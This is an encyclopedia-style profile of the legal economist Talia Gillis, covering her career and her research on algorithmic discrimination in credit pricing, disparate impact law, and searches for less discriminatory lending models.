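# Talia Gillis: career and research on algorithmic discrimination in lending

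## Training, career and the law of lending discrimination

Talia Gillis is a legal economist and professor at Columbia Law School. She studies consumer finance, and much of her recent work concerns discrimination by algorithms, especially those that set loan prices. She trained as a lawyer in Israel and England before earning doctorates in law and in economics at Harvard. In a 2020 Harvard Law School profile, she posed the question behind this work: "What does it mean for a credit pricing algorithm to discriminate?"

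The question has become pressing because lenders have changed how they set prices. Loan officers used to have some discretion to raise or lower a rate. According to Columbia Law School's *Talia Gillis* (2020), a profile from just before she arrived there, lenders increasingly let an algorithm set the price and give the officer no discretion. The algorithm uses inputs, or information about the borrower or the loan, to produce an outcome such as a predicted risk of default, an interest rate or a refusal.

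Lenders also use a wider range of inputs than before. Shops that let customers pay in installments need a decision on creditworthiness within seconds, and Gillis told Harvard Law School that the decision often depends on what sort of computer customers have, how they type and how they reached the website. Some online lenders serve people without credit scores, such as the young and recent immigrants, and may price their loans on college grades, SAT scores or the name of a school. The law forbids lenders to discriminate on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or marital status. None of these inputs is a protected characteristic, but a school or a neighborhood can correlate closely with race. An input that stands in for a protected characteristic in this way is called a proxy.

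Discrimination in the price of loans is harder to see than discrimination in who gets them. If lenders control risk by turning people away, a regulator can count the refusals. But when lenders approve nearly everyone at varying prices, minority borrowers may pay more, often without knowing what others paid. Gillis told Columbia Law School that credit is "the creator of the wealth you will have in the future." The cost of extra interest accumulates because a household that pays it has less left to save or invest.

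### Education and posts

Gillis earned a bachelor's degree in law and economics, magna cum laude, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2010, after winning the Rector Award, which goes to the top two students in the law school. During the degree she spent three months in Tanzania as a legal intern at the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda. She clerked for Justice Hanan Melcer at the Israeli Supreme Court in 2010 and 2011, then went to Oxford on a Weidenfeld scholarship and completed the Bachelor of Civil Law, a graduate degree, with distinction in 2012. Afterward she spent a summer at the Israel Antitrust Authority.

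Gillis spent most of the next eight years at Harvard. She worked first as a research assistant to Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for applying behavioral economics to regulation, and later taught in a course on government that he ran with the economist Larry Summers. Her February 2020 CV shows that she divided her time evenly between law and economics. She passed field exams in labor economics and behavioral economics, and taught in courses on psychology and economics, on development, and on the use of behavioral findings in public policy. The law school gave her a Considine fellowship in law and economics from 2013 to 2018 and a fellowship in empirical law and finance from 2018 to 2020, and she held a fellowship at Harvard's Program on Negotiation in 2018–19. She spent the summer of 2016 in the behavioral economics and data science unit of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates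 financial firms in Britain.

Gillis received a Doctor of Juridical Science, Harvard's research doctorate in law, in 2020. She received her PhD in Business Economics, a joint program of Harvard's economics department and business school, in 2022, when she was already teaching at Columbia.

Columbia hired Gillis as an associate professor in July 2020, and she held its Milton Handler fellowship from 2022 to 2025. The dean, Daniel Abebe, announced her promotion to full professor, effective July 1, 2025, in *A Message of Gratitude and Purpose* (2025). Her main course has been contracts, and she has also taught law and economics, consumer finance, and a class called Law, AI, and Other People's Money.

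In fall 2025 the dean set up a task force on generative AI in the law school's curriculum and appointed Gillis and Benjamin Liebman as co-chairs. The group consulted students, faculty, practitioners and a council of alumni. *A Year of Remarkable and Unmistakable Progress* (Abebe, 2026) lists its recommendations, which include more courses, training for students and faculty, and support for research, with the work to begin in fall 2026. The post has no direct connection with lending, but it makes her partly responsible for a question close to her research, which is what lawyers need to know about these systems to judge them.

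Gillis's affiliations outside the law school span law, economics and computer science. She is an affiliated member of two groups at Columbia's Data Science Institute, one on data, media and society and the other on financial and business analytics. Her September 2024 CV lists seats on the boards of the American Law and Economics Association (2023 to 2026) and the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (2024 to 2027). She was the 2024–25 program chair of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where she has also published some of her more technical papers. In 2024 she joined an AI advisory group at the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of the state officials who license and examine many American lenders. Her honors include the Association of American Law Schools' 2022 scholarly paper prize for "The Input Fallacy,"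 in which she argues against judging an algorithm by its inputs.

### Research on household finance

Before she studied algorithms, Gillis wrote about disclosure, a common form of consumer protection in finance. A regulator that does not want to ban a complicated product can make the seller describe it on a standard form. By the 2010s many scholars doubted that consumers understood these forms or made better choices because of them. Regulators increasingly responded by testing forms on members of the public before requiring them. In *Putting Disclosure to the Test*, Gillis (2015) asked whether these tests were good enough to support the rules that followed.

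She examined two large efforts, one by the European Union to test disclosures for investment funds and one by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US federal agency for consumer lending, to merge the overlapping mortgage paperwork required by two older statutes. The bureau's *Supporting Statement Quantitative Testing of Integrated Mortgage Loan Disclosure Forms* set out a plan to recruit 850 consumers and compare how the proposed and existing forms performed. The bureau calculated that a study of this size would have a better than 70 percent chance of detecting an effect of 15 to 25 percent. Its contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, delivered the report, *Know Before You Owe*, in November 2013, and the new forms took effect in 2015.

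Gillis found both efforts weak in two respects. The first was external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the study. A test participant has little to attend to besides the form, while a home buyer also has a waiting seller, a broker with his own views, and a stack of other documents. The second was internal validity, which is whether a study measures what its designers think it measures. These tests measured comprehension, on the assumption that people who understand a form will make better decisions, but a borrower may read the monthly payment correctly and still accept the first offer.

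Gillis concluded that rules based on such results were unlikely to benefit consumers. That conclusion goes further than the two flaws allow. A flawed test leaves open whether the form works, and understanding a loan probably helps somewhat in choosing one, even if it is far from sufficient. Her criticism of the method is harder to rebut, because a regulator that wants better decisions should measure decisions. She wanted regulators to keep testing, and proposed changes to the content and design of the studies. Her later proposals for lenders' algorithms also favor observing what happens over assuming it.

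A second line of work concerns the kind of legal rule that suits finance. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. Courts define it broadly and apply it after a client complains. In most financial regulation, an agency instead writes detailed requirements in advance and supervises the firms that must follow them. In *Fiduciary Law in Financial Regulation*, Gillis and Howell Jackson, a professor at Harvard Law School, used roughly two dozen court decisions and agency rulings to show that the two often overlap (Jackson and Gillis 2019). The duty supplements the regulations in some settings and replaces them in others, and both arrangements leave judges and agencies with recurring problems in interpreting a broad standard alongside specific rules. Lending discrimination law has a similar mixture, with detailed rules on what lenders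 may ask on an application but no such detail on what it means for a policy to discriminate, which courts must work out.

Her interest in households centers on mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to its source or label. People might spend a bonus on a luxury, for example, and leave the utility bill to their regular paycheck. In textbook economics, money is interchangeable, so they should weigh every possible use of the bonus against every other. "We are very much affected by the labels that we give money," Gillis told Columbia Law School. She told Harvard Law School that people put income and spending into separate bins, and that few make decisions according to a complete financial plan. A related tendency is present bias, a preference for rewards that come sooner.

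In 2020 she was in the early stages of studying whether workers paid every two weeks find it easier to keep enough in their accounts for large bills than workers paid monthly. She was also looking at whether gig workers, who receive small, frequent payments, struggle with a single large bill such as a mortgage payment. The answers would help governments decide how often to pay Social Security and pensions. They would also matter for lending, because a borrower who misses a payment through bad timing looks the same in a credit file as one who cannot afford the loan.

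This interest in household habits has led Gillis to study mortgages. Her 2020 CV lists a project on the timing of mortgage repayments with John Beshears, a behavioral economist at Harvard Business School. It probably led to "Consumption Responses to Mortgage Payments," a paper with Beshears and Kartik Vira that she was listing by September 2024. The same list includes "Predicting Mortgage Prepayment: Racial Disparities and Policy Implications," with Sophie Calder-Wang and Vitaly Meursault. Both papers were then works in progress, with no published findings.

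Research by others shows why prepayment matters to the study of discrimination. Borrowers prepay a mortgage when they pay it off early, usually by moving house or by refinancing, which replaces the loan with a cheaper one after interest rates fall. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that Black borrowers and Hispanic white borrowers were paying over half a percentage point more in interest than other white borrowers. It used a large sample of loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that back much of the American mortgage market. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, the difference between 6.5 and 7 percent comes to about $100 a month.

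The main cause was that White borrowers were more likely to take advantage of falling rates after their loans began, by refinancing or moving. When the researchers gave every borrower the same starting rate in a counterfactual exercise, much of the gap still appeared. So even if a lender priced its new loans equally, the groups would still pay different amounts over time.

When interest rates fall, a borrower who refinances pays off the old loan early, and the investor holding it loses the higher interest. Investors should therefore place more value on borrowers who are unlikely to refinance, and might in principle accept a lower initial rate from them. If prepayment differs by race, a model's predictions of it will be correlated with race. A lender who used those predictions in pricing could narrow or widen the racial gap, depending on what else went into the price. Gillis's study with Calder-Wang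 and Meursault addresses this subject, but until its findings appear, the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

Gillis has also studied where the data come from. Websites ask users to accept privacy terms in the form of a contract, although, as she told Harvard Law School, everyone knows that nobody reads them. She has approached the problem using the Harvard economist Oliver Hart's work on incomplete contracts. Hart starts from the fact that no contract can provide for every future event, so a great deal depends on who has the right to decide what happens in situations it doesn't cover. Such situations soon arise with personal data. A customer who gives a shop an address to receive a parcel has hardly agreed to its use in setting an interest rate years later. That project, with Jens Frankenreiter and Dan Svirsky, was also still in progress in 2024.

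### The two statutes and the two doctrines

Two federal statutes govern discrimination in American lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974, applies to all credit, including credit cards, car loans, mortgages and business loans. It forbids creditors to discriminate in any part of a transaction because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance and those who have exercised their rights under the consumer credit laws.

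The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies only to housing, but it covers sales and rentals as well as loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home. Its list of protected characteristics partly overlaps with that of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disability and familial status, which chiefly means having children at home, appear only in the housing statute, while age and marital status appear only in the credit statute. Mortgage lenders must comply with both laws. A car lender that charged unmarried people more would violate only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

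Neither statute requires lenders to charge everyone the same price. A lender may charge more to a borrower who is more likely to default, and because income, savings and credit history are distributed unequally in the United States, risk-based prices will usually differ on average between racial groups. Most disputes are about which of those differences the law allows. Courts and regulators have approached these disputes through two doctrines.

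Disparate treatment is the doctrine against treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender would violate it by adding a quarter of a percentage point to the rate of every woman who applies. A lender can violate it without being hostile to a group. Even if its figures show that one group defaults more often, it may not charge a member of that group more for belonging to it. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system may consider it as long as doing so does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 or over.

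Deleting protected characteristics from an algorithm's inputs, the easy remedy this doctrine seems to suggest, leaves their proxies in place. A lender that deliberately used postal code as a substitute for race would be liable for disparate treatment. But the law has no agreed definition of a proxy, and an algorithm can combine dozens of inputs that each carry a little information about race and that no human reader would pick out. "We shouldn't rely on our ability to pick out or identify proxies," Gillis told Columbia Law School in 2020, a year after she and the economist Jann Spiess had raised the problem in "Big Data and Discrimination."

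The disparate impact doctrine prohibits neutral-looking rules that cause unjustified disparities between groups, even without discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people may bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It has made no such ruling on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact claims under that act relied heavily on federal regulations, and their legal basis has been less secure since federal lending rules changed in 2026.

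A disparate impact case has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the plaintiff and the defendant. Suppose a bank refuses to issue mortgages smaller than $100,000.

The challenger, who may be a borrower or a government agency, must first identify a particular policy and show that it causes a disparity. Here the challenger might show that the minimum excludes a much larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants, because more of the Black applicants are buying inexpensive homes. A difference in approval rates is not normally enough without a policy that explains it.

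The lender may then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The bank might prove that small mortgages cost nearly as much to process as large ones and that it loses money on loans below the minimum.

If that defense succeeds, the remaining question is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning a policy that would serve the lender's purpose with smaller disparities. The challenger might show that a modest flat fee on small loans would cover the bank's costs and let most of the rejected applicants borrow.

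## Testing outcomes and searching for less discriminatory models

### The outcome test

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis used a simulated lender to show that deleting race and its proxies from a model's inputs does not reliably stop the model from distinguishing borrowers by race. She therefore proposed that regulators examine the model's prices rather than its inputs. Under her test, the lender first chooses its inputs and algorithm, which together give a pricing rule. The regulator then applies that rule to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers, compares the prices by group, and decides whether the differences amount to discrimination.

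A regulator can test an algorithm's pricing rule before the lender makes any loans. When loan officers set rates, a regulator could study only the prices that borrowers had already paid. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) had already noted that testing in advance makes it easier to compare lenders. Gillis adds that a regulator could keep its dataset secret so that lenders cannot tune their models to pass. She would also allow lenders to run the test themselves and report the results, though the dataset would then no longer be secret.

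The regulator can use the results to test whether the rule treats similarly situated borrowers alike. It picks the characteristics that may legitimately explain a difference in price, compares borrowers who share them, and counts only the remaining gap as possible discrimination.

That choice can determine whether a lender passes the test. Suppose Black borrowers pay 0.5 percentage points more than white borrowers on average, and the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 0.1 points. Among borrowers with the same income and loan size, the gap might be 0.3 points, and the lender fails. If the regulator also matches borrowers on credit score, the gap might fall to 0.05 points, and the lender passes with the same rule and the same prices.

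Gillis says that data cannot determine who counts as similarly situated, because the question is who *should* receive the same treatment. For example, marital status may help predict default, but lenders may not use it to set prices. If the regulator matched borrowers on everything that predicts default, no lender could fail the test. Credit scores are a hard case because they may be a source of disadvantage themselves.

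Gillis argues that this test differs from telling lenders which inputs they may use, even though someone still has to approve a list of characteristics, because the list determines which borrowers are comparable without restricting what the model can use. For example, a lender could still use on-time rent payments, which are unlikely to be on the list but may help people whom lenders have excluded, as long as using them did not create a large gap between comparable borrowers.

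The test can also show whether a new pricing rule widens or narrows disparities relative to a baseline, such as traditional credit pricing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried something similar with Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. It sent Upstart a no-action letter in 2017, and in 2019 it published results comparing the company's model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional variables. Gillis wants this kind of comparison to be central to fair lending analysis because it doesn't hold algorithms to a far harsher standard than older methods. She concedes that a fixed baseline would become too easy to beat, and suggests raising it over time. A model that halved an old racial gap could pass this comparison but fail the other one if it still charged Black borrowers more than similar white borrowers.

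Gillis leaves it to the regulator to decide how large a gap is too large. She argues that nobody can set the criteria without first settling what discrimination law is meant to achieve. This is a reasonable position for a scholar, but it weakens her claim that the test would give lenders legal certainty. They would have that only after an agency had published both the maximum gap allowed and a list of characteristics.

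The test also requires data on race, sex and other protected characteristics, which many lenders outside the mortgage market do not collect. Gillis's design avoids part of this problem because the regulator supplies the dataset of borrowers, so the lender need not ask its customers anything. She also points out that the European Union's 2021 draft of its AI law expressly let developers use protected characteristics to detect bias. But the regulator's dataset must contain each person's race as well as the lender's inputs, and few datasets will record both race and an input such as how someone types.

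### Charging for risk and charging what a borrower will pay

Whether a price gap is justified depends partly on why the lender charges different prices. Gillis (2025), in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination*, distinguishes two reasons. With risk-based pricing, a borrower who is more likely to default pays more, to cover the lender's expected losses. With demand-based pricing, which economists call price discrimination, a borrower pays more because the lender expects them to accept a higher price, so two people with the same risk of default can receive different rates. Price matching can have this effect because customers who bring in a rival's offer get a lower rate than those who never looked for one.

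In many markets, charging more to customers who are willing to pay more does little harm to the poor. People who will pay the most for opera tickets tend to be rich, and charging them high prices can keep other seats cheap. Gillis argues that the opposite is true in credit. Borrowers who accept high rates often know less about finance, compare fewer offers or need the money urgently, and minority borrowers and women are more likely to pay the higher prices. A higher rate also makes a loan harder to repay, so the practice can create some of the default risk that lenders say they are charging for.

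Gillis acknowledges that the public knows little about how lenders set prices according to what borrowers will pay. She expects the practice to grow, partly because of evidence of what lenders could earn from it. She cites a study by Gah-Yi Ban and N. Bora Keskin, which estimated that an online car lender could raise expected revenue by 47 percent by adjusting prices to predicted demand. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found less price discrimination in algorithmic lending and suggested that removing face-to-face dealings can reduce it. But a lender that has stopped its loan officers from charging as much as each borrower will pay may still train a model to do so.

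In a disparate impact case, the dispute would usually arise when the lender offers its business justification. Some regulators and litigants have read that defense to cover only disparities that come from predicting credit risk. On that reading, a lender can never justify a gap that results from charging what borrowers will pay. Others have accepted profit in general as a justification, which makes almost any such gap defensible. The challenger could still propose a less discriminatory alternative, but would struggle to find one that earned as much, because the extra profit comes from the higher prices.

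Gillis rejects both readings as too absolute. She would judge a pricing policy by the size of the disparity and the legitimacy of the strategy behind it, so a lender would need a better reason for a larger disparity. She finds a basis for this in the federal laws against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, which are separate from the discrimination statutes. Her proposal fits the harm better than an all-or-nothing rule, but it would make outcomes harder to predict. She again leaves others to set the threshold.

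### A formal search for alternatives

Lawyers broadly agree that predicting repayment is a legitimate business purpose. A case about a lender's default model may therefore depend on the final step, whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Courts have rarely reached that step, and regulators usually settle first, so there is little law on how to look for an alternative. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) formulates the search as a mathematical problem.

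They begin with two kinds of mistake. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the model refuses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would default but whom the model approves. The mistakes have different costs. If a lender stands to lose $1,000 on a default and earn $250 in interest on a repaid loan, it should approve only applicants with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. An alternative with the same overall accuracy could therefore still lose money by refusing fewer good borrowers and approving more bad ones. To rule this out, the definition requires an alternative to do at least as well as the lender's model on both rates. Among the models that qualify, the search looks for the one with the smallest disparity:

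minimize Δ(*f*) subject to FNR(*f*) ≤ FNR(*f*₀) + ε₁ and FPR(*f*) ≤ FPR(*f*₀) + ε₂

Here *f*₀ is the lender's current model, *f* is a candidate to replace it, and Δ(*f*) is the disparity between groups. The two ε terms allow for slightly worse performance and are zero by default. In the experiments, disparity meant the gap between two groups' false negative rates, or how much more often the model refused creditworthy people in one group than in the other.

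The search covers linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose total clears a cutoff. It uses mixed-integer programming, a method for optimizing when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each applicant gets a variable equal to 1 if the model makes a mistake about them and 0 otherwise. A solver then searches the possible weights, discarding sets of them once it proves they contain nothing better. It returns the best model it has found and a lower limit on the disparity of any linear model. When that model's disparity equals the limit, no linear model can do better on that data.

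Most methods for training fair models replace the count of mistakes with a smoother quantity that is easier to optimize. They run faster than the exact search, but they can fail to find a less discriminatory model even when one exists. The exact search can also support a lender's claim that no such model exists, at least among linear models using the same inputs.

Gillis and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets: 10,459 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records, and 32,561 records for predicting income, which some lenders use to assess people without credit histories. They compared men and women in the German and income data, and people with short and long credit files in the FICO data. Credit file length is not a protected characteristic, but auditors use it as a stand-in for one. The researchers trained two types of model on each dataset under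 ordinary conditions, after a tightening of credit, and after a change in repayment rates, for a total of 18 audits. They allowed an hour for the search in each audit.

The search found a less discriminatory model in all 18 cases and proved that 14 of those models were optimal. When the researchers tested the alternatives on data the search had not used, disparity fell in 15 of the 18 cases. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a common type of model, under ordinary conditions. Each cell shows the original model's figure followed by the alternative's.

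| Dataset | Disparity, audit data | Disparity, test data | False positive rate, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO result is impressive because most of the improvement held on new applicants, while each error rate rose by about one percentage point. However, the last column shows that in all 12 audits on the FICO and German data, the alternative approved a larger share of eventual defaulters in the test data than the original model did, a weakness that the count of 15 out of 18 doesn't reflect. Under the strict definition, with no allowance, none of those 12 would qualify as an alternative on the new applicants. This is partly due to sample size. The German audit fitted 56 inputs to only 200 people, so the search could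 find weights that suited those people and few others.

If a search finds a less discriminatory model, the researchers treat it as evidence that the lender should go back and build a better one, and they don't recommend putting the discovered model straight into use. A failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists, because a nonlinear model or new inputs might succeed. The researchers also warn that a dishonest lender could choose whichever measure of disparity made its model look best, and they ask regulators to specify one.

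### When fairness does not carry over

In one of the German audits, the search cut the disparity from 15 percent to zero on the audit data. On the test data, the alternative model had a disparity of 3.3 percent, slightly worse than the original model's 2.6 percent. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named this kind of failure after p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the ones that look statistically significant.

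A model's measured disparity depends partly on who happens to be in the sample. A developer who compares a thousand models and keeps the one with the smallest gap will tend, even in good faith, to pick one whose gap is small partly by chance. A 2022 project description from Columbia's Data Science Institute, with Gillis as faculty adviser, outlined a way to demonstrate this by searching a large family of models that perform about equally well, choosing the fairest, and measuring it again on data held back from the search. The 2024 paper includes experimental demonstrations and argues that rules on AI fairness should specify how to check that an improvement is real. Gillis's secret regulatory dataset would provide one such check if lenders could not keep submitting models until one passed.

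The problem complicates a popular argument for making lenders search for less discriminatory models. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, start from the finding that many different models can predict equally well while treating groups differently. They argue that a fairer model of equal accuracy therefore almost always exists, and that the lender is better placed to find it than a rejected applicant, who has neither the data nor the model. They would require lenders to make a reasonable search before using a model with disparate effects. The case for putting the burden on lenders is strong, but the duty needs to include a test on fresh data, because comparing many models creates the conditions for d-hacking.

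Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, doubt that any purely numerical definition can work. They imagine a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and approves every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. No clear line separates this deliberately absurd rule from an ordinary model that fits its data too closely, and by the time a case reaches court, there may be no unused data left to tell the two apart. The researchers conclude that courts must ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and that a simpler model deserves more trust. That favors the linear models in Gillis's search, although the German results show that even a simple model can fail when the sample is small.

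Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in the worst case, but they argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. In some of their experiments, randomly generating alternative models reduced disparity on new data at no cost to the lender.

There is also disagreement about what to measure. Caro and Nelson (2024) write in *The Arity of Disparity* that the traditional analysis tests only whether lenders' decisions are equal across groups. Gillis and her co-authors instead compared how often a model refuses people in each group who would have repaid. A lender could equalize those refusal rates and still approve far fewer applicants from one group, if fewer of them were likely to repay.

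### What lenders do

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit. The work of these units varied widely, which participants blamed on a lack of specific guidance.

Much of the work still consists of reviewing inputs. Some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists according to how safe they seem, although Gillis considers it a fallacy to judge whether a model discriminates by looking at its inputs. Many lenders also examine outcomes, often by estimating race from surname and address because they do not collect it. One institution compared a model's predictions with each group's historical default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the disparities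 worse. This test is close to Gillis's baseline comparison and sets the low standard she warned about.

When a model showed a disparity, most participants looked for an alternative by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. This approach is more likely to find a less discriminatory model, but it is also more vulnerable to d-hacking. One lender limits how many times its developers can run an automatic bias check because it fears they could work out applicants' race from the results. The limit probably also makes d-hacking harder, though that isn't its purpose.

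How much performance a lender should give up to reduce disparities is a constant source of conflict. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective." It also reports that some lenders accept a drop of one or two percentage points, while others accept any model that beats their previous one. In the interviews, one participant complained of modelers who would call a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance score meaningful. Another asked why firms let a model decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The business side made the final decision and could overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

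These accounts come from people who work in the field, and lenders with weak programs may have been less willing to talk. Still, participants said frankly that government examinations motivated their work far more than the threat of private lawsuits did. One doubted that their institution would review its models at all without the legal risk.

### The law in late 2026

That finding makes a recent change in federal policy more important. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules for implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognize disparate impact, with an official interpretation that excused practices serving a legitimate business need. In 2026 the bureau finalized a rule that removed disparate impact liability from the regulation. Black and colleagues note that this changes the agency's position but doesn't settle whether the act itself prohibits disparate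 impact, which courts have consistently found it does. A lawsuit filed on October 29, 2026 challenges the changes and may lead a court to address that question directly.

Gillis observed in her 2025 article that, without a Supreme Court ruling on the credit statute, disparate impact claims under it depended on support from the bureau and the lower courts. The bureau has since withdrawn its support.

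Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, though not over car loans or credit cards. Both laws still ban disparate treatment. State discrimination laws also still apply, since a federal agency cannot repeal them by amending its own regulation, but their coverage varies. Laufer and colleagues report that some state regulators have told firms to look for less discriminatory models during development.

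The laws against unfair practices, which Gillis proposed using against price discrimination, require weighing a practice's benefits to consumers or competition against the injury it causes. *Algorithmic UDAP* suggests that this weighing could also help decide whether a lender should switch to a less harmful model. At the federal level, however, enforcement would fall largely to the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the bureau has just given up a more established tool for the same purpose.

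## Decisions that involve people or generative AI

The outcome test suits a lender whose algorithm sets the price, because a regulator can examine that price directly. But many algorithms only inform a person's decision. A loan officer may consider a predicted risk of default before making her own decision, or an employer may read a language model's summaries of applicants' résumés before choosing whom to interview. A prediction or summary that looks fair can still lead to an unfair decision. Since 2021, Gillis has worked with several groups of co-authors to study how this happens.

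### When an algorithm advises a person

In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2022), Gillis and two researchers then at Stanford's business school, Bryce McLaughlin and Spiess, study how a person judges others with the help of an algorithm's prediction. In their formal model, the decision-maker has preferences, holds beliefs about how each group performs, and revises those beliefs after seeing the prediction. The decision-maker also knows which group a person belongs to, even if the algorithm doesn't.

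Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of men and women take a six-question math test, and men average 4.1 correct answers while women average 3.9. An evaluator wrongly believes that the averages are 4.5 and 3.5. An algorithm that ignores gender gives him a single average of 4.0, which matches the overall average he already expected, so he still scores men a full point higher. If the algorithm gives him separate averages for men and women, the gap in his scores falls to 0.2 if he trusts them completely, or to 0.6 if he gives them only half the weight.

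If the algorithm assigned the scores itself, the single average would give everyone 4.0 and leave no gap, while the separate averages would produce a gap of 0.2. Withholding gender therefore removes the disparity when the algorithm decides, but when it only advises, withholding gender leaves a larger disparity than including it. Gillis made the same general point in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2022), saying that a biased decision-maker can overturn the usual relationship between an algorithm's design and the resulting decisions.

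The example depends on the evaluator's mistake. If he had believed that men and women score equally, the separate averages would have introduced a gap. If he simply preferred men, accurate information might not have changed his scores much. He also has to realize that the single average covers everyone. If he took it as a prediction about the woman in front of him, he would raise her score. The researchers therefore claim only that excluding group information may fail to reduce disparities and may sometimes increase them.

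They tested the idea in an experiment that they registered in November 2022, with a target of 1,250 American adults from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each participant would see up to 12 profiles of people who had taken a six-question math test in an earlier study, and guess each person's score. The profiles gave the person's gender and age, and whether they had a four-year degree. Payment depended on the squared error of each guess, so participants did best by guessing honestly.

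Alongside each profile, participants saw the average score of other test-takers. The researchers randomly varied whose scores went into it.

| Other traits the test-takers shared with the profile | Participants planned, gender ignored | Participants planned, same gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 125 |
| Age range | 375 | 375 |
| Age range and degree | 125 | 125 |

The researchers used two sets of profiles that differed only in gender. They predicted that gender-specific averages would raise participants' estimates for women relative to men. Pilot data suggested that the 750 people in the two age-range conditions would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 6 percentage points.

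The experiment supported the model. Gillis gave a talk on the paper in June 2025. According to the Max Planck Society's announcement of the talk (2025), leaving protected characteristics out of a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness, and familiar assumptions about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness change when an algorithm assists a person instead of replacing one.

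Because the researchers assigned the averages at random, they could attribute differences in the estimates to the averages. The effect is unlikely to be the same size at a bank. Loan officers have experience, sales targets and supervisors, while the participants were guessing strangers' test scores for small payments. The participants saw a simple average, while an officer may see a score that combines dozens of inputs. The researchers also knew everyone's true score, whereas a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so an officer's false belief about a group could last for years.

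In another hiring experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, participants predict each worker's quiz score before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction, so the researchers can compare people's reactions with their initial beliefs.

Lenders could not easily adopt the remedy that worked in the example, because an officer who relied on separate default predictions for men and women could be liable for disparate treatment. A lender could instead hide the applicant's sex from the officer, but first names and other proxies would often reveal it. A regulator would therefore have to look at the officers' final decisions, and it would need an experiment like this one to test them in advance.

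### Explaining a decision and justifying it

European data protection law also treats a decision differently when a person takes part in it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires firms to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain important decisions that they make solely by automated means. Scholars disagree about whether this creates a right to an explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, concede that no single provision is labelled as such a right but argue that it exists. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, agree that it exists but argue that the debate has distracted from a more important question.

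An explanation describes how a model reached its result, while a justification gives the institution's reasons for designing the model that way and for using it at all. Gillis and Josh Simons, then a doctoral student in government at Harvard, illustrate the difference with a driver who is paralyzed in a crash after a wheel comes off. An investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel and the molecular structure of the car's side, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car.

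A refused loan raises the same issue. Suppose a lender turns down a recent immigrant for a $10,000 loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must give her specific reasons, which might be a short credit history and high card balances. She could then pay down her cards or correct a mistake in her file. But she wouldn't learn from these reasons why the lender treats a short history as a sign of risk. It may have trained its model almost entirely on customers with long histories. She also wouldn't learn whether the lender considered other evidence, such as rent payments. The lender may have good answers, but it could explain the refusal accurately without giving them.

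Gillis and Simons want institutions to answer questions about their decision procedures to a regulator that can penalize inadequate answers. The questions cover the goals of the procedure, the company policies behind it, what the model predicts, the training data and the choice of inputs. They also cover how human discretion interacts with the automated part and whether the company has considered the effect on overall results. Gillis's later work with McLaughlin and Spiess investigates that effect.

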